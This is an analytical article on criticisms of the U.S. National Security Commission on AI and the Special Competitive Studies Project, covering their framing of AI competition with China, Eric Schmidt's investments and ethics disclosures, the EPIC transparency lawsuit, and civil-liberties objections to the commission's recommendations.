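# Criticisms of Ylli Bajraktari's work at the National Security Commission on AI and the Special Competitive Studies Project

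## The commission, its private successor and their case for competing with China

Ylli Bajraktari (often spelled Yll in official documents) is a former Pentagon official who has run two organisations that advise the United States government on artificial intelligence. Congress created the first, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in 2018 as a temporary federal advisory body. Bajraktari directed its staff, and it issued its final report in March 2021. The second, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), is a private nonprofit that he founded in October 2021 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to carry on the commission's work. Schmidt chaired the commission and chairs SCSP.

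Both bodies hold that the United States must outcompete China in AI. Critics have complained that Schmidt advised the government on an industry in which he invested, that the commission worked in secret and gave too little weight to civil liberties, and that talk of a race with China leaves too little room for safety and arms control. Most critics name Schmidt or the commission, and few name Bajraktari. Determining who is responsible for what requires knowing how the two bodies came about and who did the work.

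### The mandate and the members

Congress set up the commission in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, one of the yearly laws that set Pentagon policy. Early briefing papers that NSCAI released in 2020, during a lawsuit over its secrecy, list the ten topics Congress assigned. The first is American competitiveness in AI, and the second is the means to "maintain a technological advantage". Next come foreign investment, research funding and the workforce, followed by the risks of military AI, including the law of armed conflict and escalation, and then ethics. None of the topics names China, but the emphasis on competition came from Congress.

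Their early planning had the same emphasis. The papers include a proposal for five working groups, two on "maintaining global leadership" and one on international competitiveness. The proposal lists treaties and arms control only as sub-items of the competitiveness group, next to export controls.

According to Inside Defense, a trade publication, the Pentagon appointed two of the 15 commissioners and the Commerce Department one. Senior members of congressional committees, from both parties, appointed the other 12. Mac Thornberry, the Republican who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, picked Schmidt. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the equivalent Senate committee, picked Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Four commissioners were serving executives of large technology companies: Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business;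 Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft's research labs; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google's cloud division. Oracle and Amazon were then fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud programme.

Schmidt was still a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, when the commission first met on 11 March 2019, and he was later accused of a conflict of interest over his private investments. Two other members came from venture capital, one of them the head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed fund. The remaining seven were mostly research managers and former officials, including Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm who had earlier worked on existential risks at Oxford.

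Schmidt and Work spoke for the commission in public. At the release of the final report, Schmidt said that winning in AI takes "more money, more talent, stronger leadership", VentureBeat reported. Work, who had pushed a strategy at the Pentagon to restore American superiority in conventional arms, made the military argument. In the commission's early press material, he described China as "all-in" on the AI competition.

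Bajraktari was the commission's executive director, not one of its 15 commissioners. He had served under Robert Work at the Pentagon and then as chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, the national security adviser. At the commission he managed a staff that included civilians and soldiers on loan from government departments. The staff and commissioners consulted hundreds of people in companies, universities, civil society and government. The commissioners adopted the final report by consensus and are formally responsible for its recommendations, but the staff played a large part in producing it. Amanda Miller, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine in October 2021, credited the commission's team with creating the 756-page document.

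### The argument of the final report

NSCAI's *Final Report* begins by arguing that a machine that perceives, judges and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military, so AI will bring great power to the companies and countries that harness it. The commissioners add that advances in AI build on themselves and reward whoever moves first. Much of the report's urgency depends on this second claim, because without it a country that fell behind could catch up later without great difficulty. The executive summary presents the claim as already known and gives no evidence for it.

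The commissioners write that America's technological predominance is under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China has the means to overtake it as the world's leader in AI within a decade if trends do not change. The strength of their claims about China varies. In the ninth chapter, NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they concede that the leading indexes generally still place the United States ahead, and give China a "reasonable chance" of taking the lead. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, describe China as already a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications.

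In the ninth chapter, the commissioners also write that China's papers, start-ups and telecoms networks are a security concern only because the country has a single-party authoritarian government that threatens American interests. Their case for competing therefore depends as much on a judgement about that government as on measurements of progress in AI.

The commissioners therefore conclude that Washington must act at once, since it is neither organising nor investing to win. Schmidt and Work defend such haste, even if little is known about AI, with a dilemma they borrow from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, in which leaders have the most room to act when they know the least and have often lost it by the time they know enough.

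The commission wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. It wanted the armed forces and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, which for the Pentagon meant common digital infrastructure, a digitally trained workforce and faster purchasing. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. Schmidt and Work put the federal cost of reviving American chip-making at perhaps $35 billion, and noted that a single plant made the vast majority of the most advanced chips, 110 miles across the water from China.

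For recruitment, the commissioners proposed a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve of outside experts, and easier immigration for skilled workers. They also proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the Vice President to write and oversee a national strategy. Schmidt and Work expected the federal government to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years. They likened the effort to the Interstate Highway System, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars. They said this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy".

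The commissioners also wanted to limit the competition. They rejected a full technological separation from China and proposed "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors, arguing that research and business ties between the two countries are often mutually beneficial and that cutting them could seriously harm Americans. They asked for a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on emerging technologies, partly to find ways to work together on climate change and disaster relief. They said they did not want a state-directed economy. They called for stronger oversight of the US government's own use of AI and a way for people affected by it to seek redress. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted Washington to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

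Even with those limits, the report is organized around winning. The commissioners called its second part "Winning the Technology Competition", and Schmidt and Work wrote that the country "must win" the AI competition that is intensifying its rivalry with China. Presenting AI policy chiefly as a contest that the United States must win against China is called race framing. Whether the report does so "chiefly" is disputed. It also has chapters' worth of material on testing, ethics and privacy, and its critics and defenders disagree about how the emphasis on competition affects that material.

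### What Congress adopted

The commission counted more than 19 of its recommendations in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October*. The act became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report, so Congress was drawing on the commission's earlier papers. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report says the commissioners chose to deliver recommendations continuously because they thought the technology was moving too fast to leave them all until the end.

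One of the commission's recommendations that became law concerns the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers and students who could not otherwise afford them. Congress created a task force on it in the 2021 act, and the provision is now in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises domestic chip production, was also in line with what the commission had urged, though the commission's contribution to that law is harder to establish.

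The larger and more expensive requests progressed more slowly. In 2023 Bajraktari was still asking for the $32 billion, the research resource itself and the Technology Competitiveness Council in the *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, submitted to the AI Insight Forum, a series of Senate meetings on AI policy.

### From commission to private project

The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt presented its successor in SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Its model was the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Kissinger led. That project brought together prominent thinkers to work out a national strategy for the Cold War. Kissinger endorsed the new venture in the announcement and said the two historical moments were similar. Bajraktari became chief executive, and Work, Thornberry and two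 former officials, Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, joined the board. Thornberry was the congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission, and Congress had named the 2021 defence act after him.

Accounts of who founded SCSP differ slightly. Schmidt said in the announcement, "I am starting the SCSP", and introduced Bajraktari as the person to lead it. The Milken Institute's *Eric Schmidt* biography likewise credits Schmidt alone. Bajraktari told the Senate that the two of them founded it together, at Kissinger's urging.

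Schmidt funded SCSP. Miller reported at the time that Schmidt was committing his own money, and in early 2022 SCSP described itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. A recent tax filing of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, published by ProPublica, lists Schmidt as the fund's president and Bajraktari as SCSP's chief executive, with other SCSP executives among the fund's best-paid employees. Unlike the commission, which reported to Congress and the President, SCSP receives money from a foundation that its own chair heads.

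SCSP continued to make the commission's case from outside government, with much of the same staff. A December 2025 version of its team page listed 23 staff members under Schmidt and Bajraktari, 14 of whom had worked for the commission. Those 14 included the commission's chief of staff, general counsel and communications director, and the official who had been responsible for its compliance with the law on federal advisory committees. Four former commissioners, including Horvitz, were on SCSP's list of current and past expert advisers.

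SCSP has since widened its activities. Its *Who We Are* page shows that by August 2026 the staff covered defence, intelligence, AI adoption and fusion energy, ran a fellowship programme and produced a podcast on Taiwan. Its most visible activity is the AI+ Expo, a technology fair in Washington that SCSP held for the third time in May 2026. GW (2026), the events calendar of George Washington University, listed Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud division among the exhibitors, alongside the Defense and Energy Departments. SCSP (2026) announced that Google was also a returning sponsor. SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027* page offers exhibitors access to more than 18,000 decision makers at the next fair, in May 2027. The fair directly pursues the commission's aim of faster AI adoption by government by bringing sellers and buyers together.

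### Bajraktari's own position

The writing Bajraktari has published under his own name is milder than the chairs' letter. *Letter from the Executive Director*, his page in the final report, does not mention China. He reports that nearly everyone the commission consulted agreed that AI is powerful, that investing more in it is urgent, and that it must be developed according to democratic principles. He adds that some people feared AI would create new problems or worsen old ones, and that the commission took them seriously, but he does not specify what they feared.

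Bajraktari's 2023 Senate statement does discuss China, but its central idea is "innovation power", which he defined as the ability to invent, adopt and integrate new technologies. He argued that innovation power strengthens a country's defence and economy together, and he tied the question of who keeps it to whether democracy prevails over autocratic rule. He judged that the United States was ahead, with almost all of the leading generative AI models, and that Beijing's strategy directly challenged that lead. He repeated the commission's earlier requests and also asked for more H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, a national commission on automation and work, and a government office to analyse long-term technology trends.

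He was also more specific about regulation than Schmidt and Work. He argued that existing agencies should regulate AI sector by sector for the time being, concentrating on uses with large consequences, good or bad, and that a central authority could later deal with problems that cut across sectors. His reason was that governments that balance innovation with safety "will gain a competitive advantage", which makes good rules partly a means of staying ahead.

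Bajraktari and Schmidt want the same things on money and institutions, and differ mostly in tone and in how much attention they give to governance. Objections to Schmidt's finances do not automatically apply to Bajraktari, his chief executive, but objections to the competition argument do, because Bajraktari has made that argument to the Senate himself.

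## Schmidt's investments and the charge of conflict of interest

While Eric Schmidt chaired a commission that urged Washington to spend far more on AI, he was investing in AI companies. Critics call this a conflict of interest because he could profit privately from the advice he gave in public office. They tend to treat three claims as one: that Schmidt broke an ethics rule, that his interests were hidden from the public, and that the commission's advice was wrong. There is strong evidence that the public could not see what he owned, but much weaker evidence that he broke a rule. The quality of the advice is a separate question.

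### The investments

In October 2022, Eamon Javers reported for CNBC that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, made a similar count using the start-up database Crunchbase. According to a syndicated article in the Sherbrooke Record, the group found dozens of AI investments in that period by Schmidt and Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm he founded. Both counts combine Schmidt's own investments with those of his firms, so they are a poor measure of how much he personally stood to gain.

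One of the companies was Beacon, which uses AI to help shippers manage freight. Schmidt invested in it personally and declared the investment to the government, but the public learned of the connection with his advisory work only when CNBC reported it. Beacon is better evidence of secrecy than of profit, because a freight business would gain from a larger federal research budget only indirectly, as any company using AI would.

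Defence contractors had a more direct interest, because the commission wanted the Pentagon to buy AI faster. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, named two in a December 2022 letter to Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary. Warren (2022), drawing on the technology site Protocol, wrote that Innovation Endeavors had invested in Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had selected for up to $950 million in contracts on a battlefield data system. Innovation Endeavors had also invested in Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's advanced research agency while Schmidt chaired the commission.

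The $950 million was a ceiling. Northrop (2022), in *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt for the magazine The Wire China, reported that Rebellion received a $1.5 million Air Force contract in 2021. She found no evidence that the government had favored any company in which Schmidt had invested.

Warren argued more broadly that the commission's recommendations could direct money to Schmidt and his business partners, who had together put more than $2 billion into AI companies. The Senate's version of a later defence bill added $75 million to carry out those recommendations. Schmidt had said that the commission helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". None of these figures is evidence that a recommendation led to public money reaching a company he owned, but a conflict of interest requires only the possibility of gain.

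Warren sent Austin ten questions and set a deadline of 17 January 2023. She asked whether Schmidt had received a waiver from the ethics rules, whether the Pentagon had known about Beacon, and whether anyone had advised him to sell it or to withdraw from related work. Neither she nor the Pentagon appears to have published an answer. In September 2023 she wrote to another Pentagon official about a different group of advisers and brought up Schmidt again, but Warren (2023) mentions no reply about him.

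### What the ethics rules require

Schmidt served as a special government employee, a part-time or temporary federal adviser who may keep private business interests but must follow federal ethics rules. The Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006) limits the category to people who work for the government 130 days a year or less. The main rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code, bars such advisers from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, those of their spouse or minor children, or those of an organisation they serve as an officer or director. There are exemptions for small holdings, and officials may grant a waiver if the interest is not large. Otherwise the adviser must stay out of the matter, but rarely has to sell anything. Breaking the rule can bring up to five years in prison.

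The law covers only "particular" matters, and the government's ethics regulations exclude broad policy choices that affect a large and varied group of people. Advice to buy from Rebellion would clearly count as a particular matter. Advice to double research spending across the field probably would not, although one could argue that AI companies are a distinct enough group for the law to apply.

An SCSP spokesperson drew much the same distinction when Northrop asked about Schmidt's conflicts, saying that the commissioners generally avoided talking about individual companies or contracts and would withdraw from a discussion if they believed they had a conflict. If that is accurate, it answers much of the legal charge. But it leaves commissioners to judge their own conflicts, and outsiders cannot check those judgements without knowing what the commissioners owned.

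The Pentagon defended a similarly narrow reading in 2023, in the exchange about the other advisers, who worked for its Office of Strategic Capital while keeping jobs at consulting and investment firms. The office steers investment towards military technology. The Pentagon told Warren that the advisers only did research and helped write internal policies, so they needed no waivers and did not have to sell anything. Warren objected that people who help set the criteria for investment also help decide which companies get the money. Her objection also applies to Schmidt, but less strongly, because the commission could only make recommendations and Congress had to decide.

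### Why the public saw nothing

Under the disclosure rules, Schmidt could properly declare an investment without the public learning of it. According to the Justice Department, special government employees file public reports only if they are paid above the rate for GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, and expect to serve more than 60 days. Advisers paid less file confidentially if their decisions could affect outside businesses. Schmidt's spokesperson has said that he volunteered his time, which would put him in the confidential group. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Confidential Financial Disclosure Report* (2020), the standard form for that group, states that its contents will not be released to anyone who requests them unless the law authorises it.

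This system exists so that ethics officials can look for conflicts without forcing part-time advisers to publish their finances. Its weakness is that the public has to trust those officials, and nobody outside government knows what they decided in Schmidt's case.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued the commission under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request existing records from federal agencies. A letter from NSCAI (2020) shows that EPIC asked for every financial and ethics disclosure the commissioners had submitted. The commission's response in November 2020 revealed that Schmidt's form was 38 pages long. EPIC (2021) noted that such forms usually reach a dozen pages at most. In *Playing Both Sides*, EPIC's lawyer Winters (2022) writes that the commission withheld all 38 pages.

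The length of the form supports both sides, because it shows that Schmidt had unusually extensive interests for a government adviser and that he declared a great many of them. Winters's partial list, compiled from public sources, includes Rebellion, the software company Abacus.AI, a 20% stake in the hedge fund D.E. Shaw, and SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company that separated from Alphabet. Northrop dates Schmidt's investment in SandboxAQ to 2022, after the commission had closed, so it could not have conflicted with his work there.

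Schmidt's ties to Google were well known, but his investments in start-ups were not. At a commission conference in 2019, he moderated a discussion between a Pentagon general and a Google executive and joked that he worked with and for both of them. "I want to make sure I disclose my conflict of interest to start with," he told the audience, according to Northrop.

The government was more open in a later case. Michigan Public (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist, helped shape the Trump administration's AI policy as a special government employee while keeping hundreds of technology investments. Ethics experts knew what his ethics waivers covered and could therefore dispute their scope, whereas no one outside government knows whether Schmidt had a waiver.

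Schmidt's representatives have consistently said that he followed the rules. One told the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates large technology companies, that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rules, and pointed out that the commission was designed to be a body of outside advisers from industry. These replies reasonably answer the charge of lawbreaking but not the complaint about secrecy, since the rules kept his investments from public view.

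### The Hillhouse investment and the 2019 emails

In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. According to the report, tax filings show that the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the foundation that later housed SCSP, put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder in 2019. Gaoling Feeder collects investors' money and passes it to a larger fund belonging to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. The larger fund held shares in Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's biggest AI developers. Hillhouse had also led a $55 million investment in Yitu, which makes facial recognition technology used by China's Ministry of Public Security. In 2021 the commission's final report described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" and an example of what the West was competing against.

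The investment is awkward given Schmidt's warnings about Chinese AI, but it is weak evidence that he gave the warnings for money, because the foundation's stake would probably lose value if American policy held back Chinese technology companies.

The Tech Transparency Project went further and suggested that SCSP "may be indirectly funded by the very Chinese AI companies" it warns about, but its evidence does not establish this. The filings show money going from the foundation to the feeder fund. For any to reach SCSP, the fund would have to pay out profits and the foundation would have to spend them on SCSP, and the group documents neither step. The most recent filing it cites valued the stake at a little over $16 million, slightly less than the foundation had put in, which gives no sign of a profit, although earlier payouts are possible. Even a profit might come from selling shares to other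 investors rather than from the Chinese companies. The group does show that SCSP's parent foundation had a financial interest in Chinese technology while SCSP was warning about it.

The group's other finding involves Bajraktari directly. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private philanthropic venture, emailed the commission's director of research and analysis, copying Bajraktari, to ask about people Schmidt might meet to discuss AI "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China that November. The research director answered the same day that they would be "happy to help out". The Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing and follow-up with past government contacts.

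If commission staff did this work on government time, it may have broken the rules. According to the Justice Department's summary, special government employees may not use their office for private gain and generally may not use official time for unauthorised purposes. The words "in a personal capacity" make it harder to defend the request as commission business.

But the emails do not show what the commission's staff recommended or whether they completed any of the tasks, because redactions hide the names of the people assigned to the tasks. The emails also do not show that Schmidt knew how his employee had made the request, or that Bajraktari approved it. Bajraktari managed the staff and could have objected once he was on the email, but there is no record of what he did.

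Schmidt met people from China's AI industry on the trip. He dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who ran an AI investment firm, and appeared at a discussion with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China. He also met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and told her that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, according to a Chinese university's summary. The Tech Transparency Project does not show that the commission's staff arranged any of these meetings, or that Schmidt made an investment as a result. SCSP declined to comment on the findings, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

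### SCSP and its sponsors

At SCSP Schmidt gives advice as a private citizen, so the rules for special government employees do not cover that work, and he can lobby for a law that benefits his investments without disclosing them. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, from July 2023, gives an example. In July 2022 Schmidt wrote to the Wall Street Journal that the bill to subsidise American chip-making was "vital", and did not mention his financial interest. His family foundation held shares in several chip companies, including Nvidia and Micron, and an investment firm he had founded held nearly a million shares in another. Unlike the foundation's gains, the investment firm's would not go to a charity.

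Schmidt has also been frank about the value of having former colleagues in government. Warren's 2023 letter quotes him as saying of people who leave the commission for government jobs, "they are your emissaries". He compared having them there to placing someone in a company so that the company will buy from you. Many of the people he was describing had worked under Bajraktari.

One of them, Chris McGuire, moved to the White House science office. In August 2021 he met Gilman Louie, who was still a commissioner. The two had already discussed plans for what became America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund that Schmidt helped finance. The fund later said that it had neither applied for nor received money under the chip law, and that Schmidt had no role in its investment decisions.

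Bajraktari has more responsibility for SCSP's corporate sponsors, since he runs the organisation. Google has repeatedly sponsored its AI+ Expo, and Schmidt still owned about $5.3 billion of stock in Google's parent company in 2022. *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025) reports that at the 2025 expo, federal purchasing experts discussed how to speed up Pentagon buying while OpenAI promoted a model already running on a government supercomputer. Goldman also attended a gala that week whose sponsors included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but the Washington AI Network hosted it, not SCSP.

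Through the sponsorship, a company that sells AI to the government helps pay for a fair whose organiser, SCSP, urges the government to adopt more AI. There is no evidence that sponsors have changed SCSP's recommendations, and the commission called for faster adoption before the fair existed.

### Whether the advice was wrong

Schmidt's investments are a good reason to check the commission's advice carefully, but they cannot show that it was mistaken. The advice was also not his alone, since all the commissioners endorsed the final report. However, four of the others were technology executives, which makes their agreement less reassuring. John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, told Northrop that he had no objection to recommendations from industry, but that industry had been "steering the ship".

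SCSP's spokesperson replied that Congress and the executive branch consult people like Schmidt to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that the government is still responsible for hearing all sides and deciding. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, agreed that the government needs such people but wanted careful ethics checks. Both replies would be stronger if lawmakers and the public had known what Schmidt owned when they weighed his advice.

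The researcher Jeffrey Ding disputed the advice on its merits. He told Northrop that the United States had an enduring lead in AI, that China was not poised to overtake it, and that AI would not have a huge effect on national security or the economy within a decade. The last claim now looks wrong. The first two are a serious challenge to the commission's urgency, and would be just as serious if Schmidt had owned no AI companies.

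Bajraktari also spoke to Northrop, but his published answers are about Schmidt's motives for public service and the report's treatment of democratic values. He does not appear to have publicly answered the criticism of Schmidt's investments or explained the 2019 emails.

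## The secrecy lawsuit and the civil-liberties objections

The public could not see Schmidt's investments, and for more than a year the commission also met in private. That changed when EPIC, the privacy group that had asked for Schmidt's disclosure form, sued the commission and won. EPIC also complained that the commission urged the government to adopt AI quickly without proposing binding limits on its use. That complaint is harder to judge, because the final report went further than EPIC later acknowledged, but not as far as EPIC had asked.

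### EPIC v. NSCAI

By the time EPIC sued, the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings. EPIC's chronology of the case lists five meetings of the full commission between March 2019 and January 2020, none of them open to the public. When the commission's initial report came out in the summer of 2019, EPIC (2019) complained that it contained no discussion of privacy or civil liberties.

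EPIC had asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February 2019. On 11 September it asked the commission itself for records and access to future meetings. Sixteen days later it sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and publish their records. In October Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order an immediate release because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The hearing revealed that the commission had no system for handling FOIA requests, and the government maintained that it did not need one.

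FOIA covers only agencies, but it defines an agency to include any "establishment in the executive branch". On 3 December 2019, Judge McFadden ruled in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that the commission was such an establishment, because Congress had described it in almost exactly those words. In the same act, Congress had exempted a separate cybersecurity commission from FOIA. The government wanted McFadden to ask instead whether the AI commission had substantial independent authority, a test that courts apply to offices inside the White House. He answered that the commission was not in the White House and that "Congress could have hardly been clearer".

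The government had argued that the commission was not an agency. After the ruling, it argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. Several earlier decisions by judges of the same court supported this position, holding that an advisory committee could not have a "double identity" as an agency. The government also argued that the two laws impose incompatible duties. For example, FACA generally requires a committee to publish its papers, while FOIA lets an agency withhold some internal deliberations.

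McFadden rejected the argument on 1 June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He relied on the two definitions of an agency in federal law. The older one covers bodies with real power of their own, such as the power to make binding decisions. In 1974 Congress added a broader definition, for FOIA only, that also covers executive-branch bodies without such power. The commission could only study and recommend, so it met only the broader definition. The earlier decisions had not considered a body of that kind, and nothing in FACA excluded one.

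McFadden also found no conflict between the duties under FOIA and FACA. A body can comply with both, since FOIA covers existing records and FACA covers upcoming meetings and papers. FACA already incorporates FOIA's exemptions. As a fallback, the government argued that FACA exempts committees made up entirely of permanent part-time federal employees, but McFadden found that the commissioners were temporary and worked only intermittently.

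McFadden dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, the Administrative Procedure Act, because the commission lacked independent power. But he held that EPIC was entitled to an order requiring the commission and its officers to open their meetings and records. Bajraktari was a defendant to the FACA claims, alongside Schmidt and the commission, because he was executive director. McFadden did not discuss in his opinion who had decided to keep the meetings closed.

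The commission held its first public plenary meeting on 20 July 2020. The following July, EPIC (2021) announced a settlement that resolved its claim for legal fees. By then it had obtained thousands of pages of records.

Levine (2020) notes in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that the commission published its first set of recommendations in March 2020, four months before the public could watch it deliberate. National security explains only part of the secrecy. The commissioners received classified briefings, but FOIA exempts classified information, so the commission could have obeyed the law without publishing secrets.

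### What the records showed

The records are better evidence of what the commission read and discussed than of misconduct. One set included emails about a footnote in its 2019 interim report that sharply criticised the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. The commission redacted the email writers' names. The interim report itself called the law "a significant obstacle" to standardising privacy rules, according to EPIC's *Report Raises New Concerns About Privacy Safeguards for US AI Deployment*.

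Another release contained a report on Chinese surveillance. The report described the consequences of China's AI use as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. EPIC does not point to any recommendation that the United States adopt similar surveillance.

The commission also received an outside presentation on using psychology and AI to prepare a workforce. The presenters endorsed software that screens job applicants and argued that hiring quickly matters as much as choosing well. Winters objects that there is substantial evidence that such tools cannot currently be accurate or free of bias. Hearing the presentation does not mean the commission adopted its recommendations, but no critic could have responded to it in the closed meetings.

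Neither law gives the public similar access to SCSP. FOIA does not cover it because it is not a government agency. FACA applies to groups that Congress, the President or an agency sets up, or that the President or an agency uses to obtain advice. None of them set up SCSP, and a private group does not become a federal committee by offering the government opinions. The same people can therefore continue much of the commission's work without opening a meeting or answering a records request. Other think tanks, including EPIC, are equally exempt. SCSP differs because it inherited its programme and many of its staff from a public body that a court had ordered to open its meetings and records to the public.

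### The demand for binding limits

In its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (September 2020), EPIC agreed with much of what the commission had written about fairness, accountability and individual rights. Its main objection was to how the commission proposed to protect them. The commission's first two quarterly reports that year contained dozens of proposals for legislation, on subjects such as research funding, tax credits and a digital academy, and 65 pages of draft statutory text. On ethics, the commission asked Congress for little more than an expert board, some sharing of training programmes, a strategy for documenting AI systems, self-assessments by agencies and critical questions to officials.

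EPIC wanted Congress to require every federal agency to evaluate an AI system before using it and to let anyone affected by the system learn the factors and logic behind its output. Congress would also ban secret profiling and general-purpose scoring of citizens. EPIC also thought the commission's push to buy commercial AI quickly made ethical design harder, since an agency that buys a finished product has little say in how the developer built it.

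Two commissioners had already answered this kind of demand at the July public meeting. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that people were still learning how to put principles such as fairness into practice, and that asking Congress to legislate on them would be difficult. Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, said that a law is "a snapshot in time" and that other bodies can move faster. EPIC replied that a statute could set minimum standards while agencies worked out the details, and that Congress could amend it later. EPIC's argument is stronger, because worries about Congress acting too slowly or too soon did not stop the commissioners from sending it draft laws on other subjects. Horvitz's objection applies to some extent to detailed technical standards, but much less to a ban on secret profiling.

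Other groups made similar objections. In *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which advises governments, complained that an earlier set of draft recommendations used the words "privacy" and "fairness" throughout its 263 pages but included no specific proposals to apply them. After reading the draft final report, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021) welcomed the commission's support for collecting less personal data. But it wrote that the public had had too few chances to comment, and that the commission had left legal reform to others and condemned China's surveillance of Uyghurs without proposing any ban on face surveillance in the United States.

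The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made its own records request, asking what AI tools the intelligence agencies were using and what rules constrained them. Axios' *ACLU to FOIA information about national security uses of AI* (2021) reported that the commission's final report had partly prompted the request. Patrick Toomey (2021), in *The Government is Racing to Deploy AI*, wrote that the government was rushing to deploy AI while its plans for protecting civil liberties had "barely taken shape". Toomey was criticising the government's plans as much as the commission's, but the commission was asking agencies to speed up when outsiders knew almost nothing about the systems already in use.

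### Chapter 8 of the final report

The commission's fullest answer to these objections is the eighth chapter of its final report, on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. EPIC wrote its comments before the draft report appeared in January 2021, so they do not assess that chapter. Two law firms summarised the recommendations in Wiley Rein's *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation* (2021). The last column of the table gives the effect each proposal would have had if the government had adopted it.

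| Subject | Recommendation | Effect if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Congress should make the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies assess the risks and civil-liberties effects of new or substantially updated AI systems that involve US persons; the President should act if Congress does not | Binding on agencies |
| Review before use | National security agencies should have to reduce risks to rights, document the risks they accept and name a team to review systems before deployment | Binding on agencies |
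| Redress | The FBI and Homeland Security should review whether people can challenge the use of AI against them; the Attorney General should issue guidance on due process | Reviews and guidance |
| Oversight bodies | The government should strengthen the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines surveillance and counterterrorism programmes, and give Homeland Security's privacy and civil rights offices a larger role | Stronger oversight and advice |
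| Legal limits | A task force should study the gaps and recommend laws and regulations, including standards for biometric technology such as facial recognition | Advice only |

Winters wrote in 2022 that the commission "paid lip service" to democratic values and made no specific recommendations to Congress to protect individuals. The first row of the table contradicts that, and so does EPIC's own *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021). Published the week the commission's report came out, it credits the commission with urging mandatory assessments and an independent auditor for AI systems. EPIC's narrower complaint holds up, because the commission proposed binding procedures but did not ask Congress to prohibit any use of AI. An agency could still deploy a facial recognition system after assessing it and documenting the risks.

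The omission was deliberate. In NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*, the commissioners write that they will not "draw all of the lines" for what is permissible. They note that agencies already operate under the Constitution, the courts and congressional oversight, which is a fair reply to the claim that government AI is lawless. But they also concede that police use of facial recognition may be outpacing the rules, and they cite the same government study of racial differences in error rates that EPIC had cited to them. They still left the question of legal limits to the task force.

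In Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021), EPIC's John Davisson called mandatory risk assessments one of the most important reforms in the report. But he said the commission was supposed to recommend limits itself and was instead leaving that to "the next advisory body". He also wanted more human rights advocates on the commission.

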